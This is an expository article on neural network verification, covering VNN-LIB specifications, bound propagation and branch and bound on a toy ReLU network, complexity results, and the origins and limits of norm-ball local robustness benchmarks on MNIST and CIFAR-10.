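# Benchmarks and specifications in neural network verification research

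## What a verification problem is

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot prove this because it shows only how the network behaves on the inputs sampled, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes that there are effectively infinitely many others. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, has to reason about every input in the set at once.

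Verification treats a neural network as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each label the image might carry. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each result. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged (the unit is then active) and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is inactive). Everything else in a plain ReLU network is linear, so the ReLUs cause nearly all the difficulty in proving things about it.

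*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains why proving a network fully correct is hopeless for most tasks that people train networks on: the tasks have no mathematical definition. Alan Turing could prove in 1949 that a routine computed the factorial because the factorial has such a definition, but there is none for whether a photograph contains a cat. People can instead specify narrower properties, such as that a collision-avoidance network should turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left, or that a tiny change to a photograph should not change its label. A proof then covers only the specified property.

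### Properties, counterexamples, sat and unsat

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, put the problem in one line. Given a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, decide whether

for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

P and Q together form the specification. Both usually consist of linear inequalities. For example, P might confine each input to an interval, and Q might require the first output to exceed the second. A counterexample is an x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q. The property holds exactly when no counterexample exists.

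Verifiers look for counterexamples, so a specification in VNN-LIB, the field's common text format, lists the conditions that an input and its output would have to satisfy to break the property. The verifier answers "sat" if some input meets these conditions, which makes the property false, and "unsat" if none does, which makes it true. These terms come from satisfiability solvers, and newcomers regularly read them backwards. For example, the sample query in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) ends by asserting that output Y0 is at most output Y1, so a verifier that answers "unsat" has proved that Y0 is always larger than Y1.

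As Cordeiro and colleagues complain, the person who writes the specification has to negate the property by hand. Negation changes the property's logical structure as well as its inequality signs. "The correct label outscores every other label" is a chain of ANDs, and its negation is a chain of ORs: label 1 scores at least as high as the correct label, or label 2 does, and so on. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) state in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that image-classification properties need this disjunctive form. A mistake in the negation can produce a well-formed file that specifies a different problem.

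### A network small enough to solve by hand

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. Each input lies between −2 and 2. Write â and b̂ for the numbers that enter the two units, and a and b for the numbers that leave them:

- â = x₁ + x₂ and b̂ = −x₁ − x₂
- a = max(â, 0) and b = max(b̂, 0)
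- y = −a − b

The property to prove is y > −5. As assertions in the style of VNN-LIB, with numbering from zero, it becomes:

```
(assert (>= X0 -2.0))
(assert (<= X0 2.0))
(assert (>= X1 -2.0))
(assert (<= X1 2.0))
(assert (<= Y0 -5.0))
```

The last line is the negated property. The verifier should return "unsat" because y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which never falls below −4. Such a simple formula for y is available only because the network is tiny.

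Bound propagation, the method that scales, computes a guaranteed range for each layer's values from the ranges of the layer before. In its simplest form, the ranges are intervals. Two inputs in [−2, 2] have a sum in [−4, 4], so â lies in [−4, 4], as does b̂. The ReLUs replace negative values with zero, so a and b lie in [0, 4] and y = −a − b lies in [−8, 0].

The true minimum is −4 and the computed bound is −8. The threshold of −5 falls between them, so the calculation does not settle whether the property holds. It only fails to rule out y = −8. The bound is loose because y = −8 would need a = 4 and b = 4 together, but b̂ is always −â, so the two units can never both be active. The interval method misses this dependence because it bounds each quantity separately.

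One remedy is to split the problem into cases. Unit a is either inactive (â ≤ 0) or active (â ≥ 0), and in each case the unit is linear.

| Quantity | No split | Unit a inactive | Unit a active |
|---|---|---|---|
| â | [−4, 4] | [−4, 0] | [0, 4] |
| a | [0, 4] | 0 | [0, 4] |
| b̂ = −â | [−4, 4] | [0, 4] | [−4, 0] |
| b | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | 0 |
| y | [−8, 0] | [−4, 0] | [−4, 0] |

Both cases give y ≥ −4, and every input falls into at least one of them, so the property holds. In the active case, a verifier that recomputed b̂ from the input intervals alone would get [−4, 4] again and could prove only y ≥ −8, so it has to keep track of the relation b̂ = −â. Bunel and colleagues describe tools that do this by propagating linear expressions in the inputs or by passing the constraints to a linear-programming solver.

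Splitting the inputs also works. Dividing the square of inputs at zero along each axis gives four quarters, and plain intervals are enough to show that y ≥ −4 in each: b is 0 where both inputs are positive, a is 0 where both are negative, and â and b̂ lie in [−2, 2] in the two mixed quarters. This takes little computation with two inputs, but halving each of thousands of inputs would create too many regions to check, so Bunel and colleagues developed a rule for choosing ReLUs to split on.

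A verifier can also tighten the bounds without splitting. When a ReLU's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output is never above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For both units here that line is (z + 4)/2, so a + b ≤ (â + 4)/2 + (−â + 4)/2 = 4, which gives y ≥ −4 in one step. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 as the refined lower bound for this network, but that cannot be right, because the inputs (2, 2) give y = −4.) Tighter bounds take more time per case but reduce the number of cases, and much of verifier design involves balancing the two.

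Branch and bound combines these steps into an algorithm. The verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, picks one, splits it, and computes a lower bound on each part. It discards any part whose bound proves the property. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and returns "sat"; if the list becomes empty, it returns "unsat". Suppose the property had been y > −3. The two cases would still have lower bounds of −4, which neither prove nor refute the property, but evaluating the network at (2, 2) gives −4, which refutes it.

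### Searching for counterexamples

The standard way to look for such a point is projected gradient descent (PGD). From a starting point, the search repeatedly takes a step of fixed size α in the direction that makes the network do worse, and then moves the result back into the permitted set if it has strayed outside:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

L measures how badly the network is doing, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, and Π moves the point back into the input region, which for a box means clipping each coordinate. On the toy network with L = −y, a search starting at (0.5, 0.3) reaches (2, 2) within a few steps. A search starting at (0, 0) stays there because both ReLUs are at their kink, where software usually takes the slope to be zero. Researchers therefore often restart the search from many random points.

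In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images and found that the searches ended at very similar values of the loss L. They took this as evidence that gradient methods rarely miss points with much higher loss, but granted that isolated ones may exist. Because PGD could miss such a point, it can refute a property by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds.

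### Sound, complete, and out of time

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it can decide every instance given enough time. Interval propagation is sound because its ranges always contain the true values, but it is incomplete and can only return "unknown" on the toy network. Adding branch and bound, with exact linear reasoning in each case, makes the method complete as well, because a ReLU network has finitely many combinations of active and inactive units and is linear once a combination is fixed.

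Several kinds of tools compete. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that Ladner and colleagues describe, runs PGD, then bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if both fail. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and answers "unsat" if none it finds violates the property. Its developer correctly calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. Theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic. Roy and colleagues point out that verifiers often treat a network as a function on the real numbers, although computers run it with rounded ones.

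A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide whether a property holds only if it has unlimited time. Benchmarks therefore set a time limit for each problem, and the network, the specification and the time limit together make up an instance. A timeout leaves the property undecided and is not evidence that it is false, or that it is true but hard to prove.

### How hard the problem is

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim was right, but the proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and a fast method for solving any one such problem would yield a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

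The hardness half of the argument uses ReLUs to encode logical formulas. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes OR, since it equals 1 when at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Combining such pieces can encode any formula in the logic problem 3SAT, so that a counterexample to the network's property gives values that make the formula true. The difficult part is ruling out inputs between 0 and 1, which match no logical assignment.

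To show that verification is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input that violates the property and running the network on it, but they did not show that such an input can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active. This reduces the problem to a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, so verification can be done efficiently for any fixed number of ReLUs. In general, it remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

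Deciding whether a counterexample exists is the NP-complete problem. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complementary problem. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies it as coNP-complete even for networks four units wide. This difference matters in practice because a "sat" answer comes with an input that anyone can check by running it through the network, while no comparably short evidence is known for "unsat" in general.

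Two later results rule out easy ways around this hardness. A network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n units divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is linear. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a standard assumption about 3SAT, checking these regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The exponent is small for networks with few inputs and few layers, but image classifiers have many of both. Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that hard instances still exist when a little random noise is added to the weights, so the hardness does not depend on artificially exact values. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

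Worst cases are a poor guide to actual running times. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They could still prove several properties because many of the ReLUs did not need splitting during the search. NP-completeness predicts that no verifier will be fast on every problem, and that running times will vary widely between problems that look alike. Ladner and colleagues report such variation for the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 image-classification problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. For one network design on one image collection, the share of timeouts was 14.33% or 1.32%, depending on the size of the image change that the network had to withstand and on how it had been trained to withstand it.

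### The shared test material

Two image collections recur throughout the field. MNIST consists of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier for it takes 784 inputs and chooses among ten labels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier takes 3,072 inputs. Verifiers still time out on problems that use these collections, though both are tiny by the standards of modern image recognition.

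Researchers compare verification tools at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. A benchmark in the competition is a set of related instances. Proposers submit the networks in the exchange format ONNX and the specifications in VNN-LIB. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. The 2026 edition covered 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total.

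### The decisions behind a benchmark

The toy problem arrived with everything settled: the network, the box of inputs, the threshold. In a real benchmark somebody chose each of these. A choice may serve meaning, because a proof would then tell a user something worth knowing, or tractability, because few inputs, ReLU layers and linear conditions are what verifiers handle well. Whoever builds or judges a benchmark has to decide:

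1. what the property demands of the outputs, and whether it concerns one input at a time or compares several;
2. which inputs it covers, from a small box around one test image to the entire input space;
3. whether the requirement comes from an application, and who there would vouch for it;
4. which networks to include, of what size and architecture, and how to train them;
5. which instances to keep, in what mix of true and false properties, and with what time limits;
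6. who selects the benchmarks that count towards a comparison;
7. how many points a proof, a counterexample, a timeout and a wrong answer earn or lose;
8. how to check "sat" answers under rounded arithmetic, and "unsat" answers at all;
9. what to report about hardware, tool settings and unsolved instances, so that a reader can tell a better method from a luckier set-up.

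## Asking for robustness around a test image

Most verification researchers make the first two of these decisions in the same way. They take one image from a test set, define a small box around it, and check whether the network labels every image in the box correctly, a property called local robustness.

### From the definition to a query

Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, y its label, and fⱼ(x′) the score that the network gives label j on an altered image x′. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

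for every x′ in [0, 1]ᵈ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, f_y(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every label j ≠ y.

The distance here is the largest change to any single pixel, called the maximum norm or ℓ∞. All the pixels may change at once, each independently by up to ε, so this "norm ball" is a box.

Papers define y differently. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the true label, so a misclassified image fails with the unaltered image as the counterexample. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses whatever label the network gives to x, so a network can count as robust on an image it misclassifies. The two definitions agree on every image that the network classifies correctly.

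To turn the definition into a query, each pixel needs a lower bound of max(0, xᵢ − ε) and an upper bound of min(1, xᵢ + ε). Suppose that the image shows a 7, that ε is 0.1, that pixel 0 is black (value 0) and that pixel 300 is mid-grey (value 0.5). In the style of VNN-LIB:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 0.1))
...
(assert (>= X300 0.4))
(assert (<= X300 0.6))
...
(assert (or (>= Y0 Y7) (>= Y1 Y7) (>= Y2 Y7)
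            (>= Y3 Y7) (>= Y4 Y7) (>= Y5 Y7)
            (>= Y6 Y7) (>= Y8 Y7) (>= Y9 Y7)))
```

The last assertion is the negated property. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which need 1,568 bounds, and nine wrong labels, which need nine comparisons, for a total of 1,577 linear inequalities. A counterexample must satisfy all of the bounds and any one of the comparisons. The file also declares 784 input and 10 output variables, one per line, so it has more than 2,300 lines. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that it takes a couple of thousand lines to express one line of mathematics. A CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144 bounds and the same nine comparisons. The number of layers in the network does not affect the file.

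The treatment of ties and the scale of the pixels can each change the problem without anyone noticing. Tjeng and colleagues count only a strictly higher wrong score as a counterexample, so a tie violates the property above but not theirs. Many image classifiers expect normalised inputs, with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation σ, and in those units the radius is ε/σ. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that such steps commonly happen outside the network file and that VNN-LIB has no way to record them.

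### Four definitions of robustness

The word "robust" has several meanings in this literature. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) sets out four and traces each to a way of training networks. In the table, ‖·‖ is a distance, and every condition must hold for all x′ in the ball around x.

| Definition | Condition on the output | Extra constant |
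|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | label y has the highest score | none |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ | L |
| Strong classification robustness | f_y(x′) > η | η |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because x′ is never further than ε from x. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, because it allows the output to jump by δ right beside x, where the Lipschitz condition allows almost no change. Strong classification robustness interprets the outputs as probabilities. If η is above one half, it implies classification robustness, since no other label can have a higher probability than the correct one. With η = 0.4, the correct label could have a probability of 0.42 while another has 0.45, so the implication no longer holds.

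Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues use an ambiguous digit to which the network gives a 51% chance of being a 7. Suppose the other 49% goes to 9, and δ is 0.05. If the worst alteration in the ball lowers the probability of a 7 to 49%, the label flips to 9 and classification robustness fails, but standard robustness holds because each probability has moved by only 0.02. If the alterations can only raise the probability of a 7, and the largest rise takes it to 91%, classification robustness holds because the label never changes, but standard robustness fails because the probability has moved by 0.40.

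The same thing happens in trained networks. Casadio and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on small classifiers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the MNIST format, using 200 test images and ε = 0.1. One network, trained for Lipschitz robustness, satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the images, classification robustness on 34% and Lipschitz robustness on none. The choice of constants explains part of this spread. Casadio and colleagues set δ to 10, on raw scores that could range from −100 to 100, and L to 10, which permits a change of only 1 at the edge of the ball. Still, a reader told that a network is "robust on 100% of test images" needs to know which definition and constants were used.

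Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification versions, because an image near a true class boundary perhaps ought to change its label when perturbed. At worst, two images with different labels have overlapping balls, so the specification contradicts itself and no network can satisfy it. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the closest two MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in the maximum norm, so balls of radius 0.1 never overlap. Balls of radius 0.2 around that pair do overlap, which is a contradiction only if the two labels differ.

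Image benchmarks nevertheless settled on classification robustness, which the query above encodes. It has no second constant to justify. It also avoids softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Softmax never changes which score is highest, so a verifier can compare the raw scores. Conditions on the probabilities would need softmax, which Marabou could not handle. Lipschitz robustness puts inputs and outputs into the same inequality, which the general form that Alberti and colleagues give for a VNN-LIB specification does not allow. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) defines Lipschitz robustness for a drone's controller but reports results for a weaker property that amounts to standard robustness. Specialists still define robustness differently, with Cordeiro and colleagues using the standard version and Alberti and colleagues the classification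 version.

### Certified accuracy

A proof for one image says little about a classifier, so researchers repeat the query over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust. Adversarial accuracy is the share that really are robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. An attack such as PGD gives an estimate from the other side, since it may miss counterexamples:

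certified accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

At radius zero, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, robust accuracy is just ordinary accuracy. At larger radii the gap between the two outer figures measures what nobody knows. Tjeng and colleagues' results for two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 show how much it can vary:

| Share of test images | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
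|---|---|---|
| Correct when unaltered | 98.11% | 95.82% |
| Correct under PGD | 95.89% | 88.49% |
| No counterexample from the verifier | 95.62% | 85.64% |
| Proved robust | 95.62% | 69.19% |

For the convolutional network, the last two figures coincide because the verifier reached a result for every image. This was the first exact adversarial accuracy for an MNIST classifier at that radius. The best earlier method had certified 94.18% on the same network. For the other network, the verifier reached the 1,200-second limit on about 16% of the images. The certified accuracy of 69.19% therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network, and a better verifier could raise it without any change to the weights.

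One can also ask how far the nearest adversarial example is from x, instead of fixing a radius in advance. Bastani and colleagues call this distance the pointwise robustness of the network at x. A verifier can approximate it by repeating the query with larger and smaller radii. A verifier that often fails to prove robustness where it holds will underestimate the distance. Tjeng and colleagues found that on their small MNIST networks, the best bound from incomplete verifiers was less than half the true distance, so a network robust to 0.1 would have been certified only for a radius below 0.05.

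### How the form became standard

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They measured the changes by Euclidean distance and did not yet use a box. They tried images from MNIST and from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for every one they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise did far less damage. Even when it made the digits barely readable, one classifier was still right about half the time.

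*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the customary radius, a limit on how much each pixel may change, with two unrelated justifications. The first was precision. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so they argued that a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. Their radius for ImageNet, 0.007, matched the smallest bit of the image encoding. For MNIST they used 0.25, about 64 grey levels, which they justified instead by arguing that each pixel means either ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. They also explained why classifiers react to small changes. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by εmn, which becomes large when n is large.

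Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that did not depend on the attack, because networks retrained against one attack often looked robust only to that attack. They expressed local robustness as a system of constraints and tested this approach on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a radius of 20 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.08. They searched only the region around each image where the network is linear, which kept the problem solvable but meant their figures were estimates, not proofs.

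Verification research had begun with controllers, for which engineers could write requirements. Image classifiers have no such requirements, so in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) assumed instead that a person would see the same thing throughout a region the user chooses around an image. Their verifier checks that the label is constant in that region. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet.

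The need to compare results then helped fix the choice of images, networks and radii. Tjeng and colleagues obtained trained networks from the groups that had developed robust training methods, and verified them at the radii for which those groups had trained them: 0.1 to 0.4 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They could then compare their bounds with the published ones for each network. Later authors who wanted to make the same kind of comparison had good reason to keep the same images, networks and radii. Tools were also built around these datasets. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab describes its *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks* as an analyser for networks based on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. *VNN-COMP 2023 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) uses an MNIST classifier with one input image as its example of an instance. Two years later,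 Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen wrote that the vast majority of work on local robustness still concerns maximum-norm balls.

### Why the form is convenient

This is partly habit, but the form also saves work for nearly everyone involved, starting with the person who writes the specification. The dataset's labels already give the required outputs, so no expert has to say what the network should do. The specification only adds the assumption that the label stays correct within ε of the image, and the same template works for clothing, digits and traffic signs. Albarghouthi gives this generality as one reason why robustness is the most-studied property of neural networks.

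A maximum-norm ball is convenient for the verifier because it is a box with one interval per input, which is what bound propagation starts from. Interval methods have to enclose a Euclidean ball in a box first. In 784 dimensions, the corners of that box are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the verifier has to account for a great many images that the property doesn't cover.

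A small box also keeps most of the ReLUs either always active or always inactive. Tjeng and colleagues could show this in advance for all but 121, on average, of the 4,804 ReLUs in the convolutional network in the table above. When they computed the bounds on the ReLUs' inputs over all possible images instead of the box, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

Because the output condition is linear, a verifier can check it by bounding the differences between scores. In an example adapted from Albarghouthi, a verifier has computed a classifier's two scores as 2 + s and 4 + s + t, where s and t can each be anything from −1 to 1. The scores' separate ranges, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, so they don't settle which score is higher. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels s and leaves 2 + t, which lies in [1, 3], so the second score is always higher. Each of the nine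 comparisons for a digit is a subtraction of this kind, which the verifier can treat as one more linear layer.

The builder of a benchmark can adjust its difficulty by changing the radius ε. At ε = 0 there is nothing to prove beyond the classification itself. At ε = 0.5 every MNIST box contains the same uniformly grey image, so no network can be robust at two images with different labels. The hard instances lie somewhere between, where the box is too wide for quick bounds to prove robustness and too narrow for an attack to find a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues observed that PGD was most likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the box. Changing the radius is a reliable way to adjust difficulty only if the network stays fixed. On networks of one design, each trained for its own radius, their average times were 7.3 seconds at 0.2 and 5.1 seconds at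 both 0.3 and 0.4. A radius chosen to make verification hard also need not match any change that matters in use.

Instances are very easy to produce. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so two networks and three radii make 60,000 problems, and a short script can write all the files. Solving them is also practical, at least on small networks. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to decide robustness over the whole test set for the convolutional network.

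Finally, machine-learning researchers already report accuracy under attack, and certified accuracy can be listed alongside it for the same images and radii. They had reason to want it because several defences that seemed to work when published later failed against attacks designed to break them. A sound proof for a box rules out every attack that stays inside it, including those nobody has invented yet.

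## What a norm-ball proof shows and what it leaves out

Several researchers suspect that the field verifies norm balls mainly because they are feasible to verify. In his chapter on properties, Albarghouthi lets readers specify any property they like, even a useless one, but warns that later chapters will keep only those that suit the verification algorithms. He calls finding the right property one of the hardest problems in verification and the least discussed. Alberti and colleagues complain that research still centres on local robustness and that VNN-LIB's designers had that property in mind. Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a "geometric" property, meaning one that doesn't refer to what the data mean.

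*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct evidence that verification tools limited the questions researchers could ask. Local robustness treats every wrong label alike, but for a self-driving car, mistaking a dog for a cat is probably acceptable, while mistaking a tree for another car is not. Expressing that difference required the probabilities that softmax computes. Most earlier verifiers could not check such a specification because they accepted only conditions that were linear in the network's outputs.

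Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the harshest version of this criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They were criticizing research on defending classifiers against attack, which uses the same norm balls as verification. They counted well over fifty papers that followed one set of rules (take a random test image, change it by at most ε, cause an error) and judged that these were toy games with no link to a specific security concern. The group included Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had established the error rate inside a norm ball as a measure of robustness.

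Norm-ball robustness could be worth proving even though people chose it for convenience. That depends on which inputs the proofs cover and whether the required label is right for all of them.

### From proved images to new ones

Suppose a verifier proves local robustness at 90 of 100 test images. Each proof covers every image in the norm ball around its test image and none outside it. A new image will almost never fall inside one of these balls. The two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart, so a ball of radius 0.3 around one test image contains no other. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that the verified balls around training images contained no test images either.

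The 90 proofs therefore prove nothing about any other image, but they can be used to estimate the network's certified accuracy. If the 100 images are a random sample of those the network will be given, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 82.4% to 95.1%. With 9,000 proofs out of 10,000, it would narrow to between 89.4% and 90.6%. Even with 100 proofs out of 100, the lower limit would be 96.4%. All of these intervals assume random sampling, so they mean little if somebody picked the images because a verifier could handle them, or if the network will be used on a different kind of image.

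Certified accuracy is also an average over the balls, although a verifier considers the worst case inside each one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the usual robustness score is not a worst-case guarantee for this reason. An attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one of the ten where the proof failed. With less effort, an attacker can submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed made this attack easier by raising the error rate on unaltered images.

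One way to cover new inputs is to run the verifier on each one as it arrives. Some classifiers do this with fast bounds and return a certificate along with the label. The true label of a new image is unknown, however, so the certificate can only show that the network's label is constant around that image, not that the label is correct. A benchmark score alone is an estimate and does not guarantee anything about future inputs.

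### Harmless changes outside the ball

On CIFAR-10, a common radius is 2/255, or about 0.8% of the pixel range. Brightening a photograph by 5% of the range changes its pixels by more than six times that radius. The brightened photograph also lies outside the larger ball of radius 8/255 that is commonly used, although most people would barely notice the difference.

Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel takes it further still. Here is a row of pixels across a vertical stroke with soft edges, before and after the shift:

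| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two rows are 0.5 apart in the maximum norm, and would be 1 apart if black met white directly. A ball of radius 0.5 already contains the uniformly grey image, so no usable radius includes the shifted digit. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in all the usual norms.

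Gilmer and colleagues also tried larger changes on the strongest MNIST defence of the time, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that limit. One attack altered only background pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Both attacks go far outside the ball, so they don't contradict the network's robustness at 0.3, but they make it hard to treat robustness inside the ball as a sign of robustness in general.

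Real attackers have no reason to stay inside the norm ball. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to evade automatic detection, and their viewers tolerate the worse picture. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example.

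Defenders of norm balls reply that local robustness is at least a necessary condition. If people would give the same label to every image in a small ball, a network that labels one of them differently has made an error, regardless of how it performs elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues write that the norm ball was originally meant to carry a known label over to nearby images, and that it is difficult to evaluate a classifier automatically anywhere else in the input space.

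The reply is sound if the goal is a network that is right on every image people can label, but weaker if the goal is one that works in normal operation. Brightness changes of up to 2/255 form a single line through the ball, and almost everything else in the ball is pixel-by-pixel noise that a camera may never produce. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require particular behaviour on inputs that a network will never encounter. They explain that specifications use small balls around known inputs because, in most cases, nobody has a mathematical definition of the inputs the network will encounter. A network could therefore fail the norm-ball test and still cope with every change of lighting, or pass it and cope with none. Proofs about brightness or position need specifications that describe those changes.

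### Label changes inside the ball

The same reply assumes that the correct label is constant throughout the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST. Let ε\*(x) be the smallest change that would lead people to give image x a different label. If x is a 3 and ε is larger than ε\*(x), the ball contains an image that people read as another digit, say a 5, but the specification still requires the network to call it a 3. A network proven to satisfy the specification is therefore guaranteed to misclassify that image. Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network's output stays the same when the correct label changes.

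To find some, their algorithm took a test image, found the image of a different digit that came closest to it after small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards that one as far as ε allowed. They made 100 such images for each type of norm. One author also altered 50 test images by hand, in a pixel editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original.

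| Share of altered images with a new label | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the algorithm | 21% | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

All the raters agreed on the labels for 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so they were not simply careless.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the raters 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proofs would lead one to expect roughly these figures, because the network nearly always kept the original label and so agreed with the raters about as often as they had kept it too. The proof was correct, but the 87% did not measure accuracy as people would judge it.

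Training for robustness seems to make this failure more common. Among the images at ε = 0.3 that had changed label, the labels from an undefended network matched the raters' labels on 33%, while those from a network trained with PGD at that radius matched on none. The sample is small, since only about a fifth of the algorithm's images had changed label. Across a series of networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people also fell as the training radius increased.

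Measurements of real datasets appear to support the opposite conclusion. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the smallest maximum-norm distance between any two training images with different labels.

| Dataset | Customary ε | Smallest distance between different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
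| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and ImageNet had a handful of similar cases. The distance in every row is more than twice ε, so balls around differently labelled images don't overlap and the specifications don't contradict one another.

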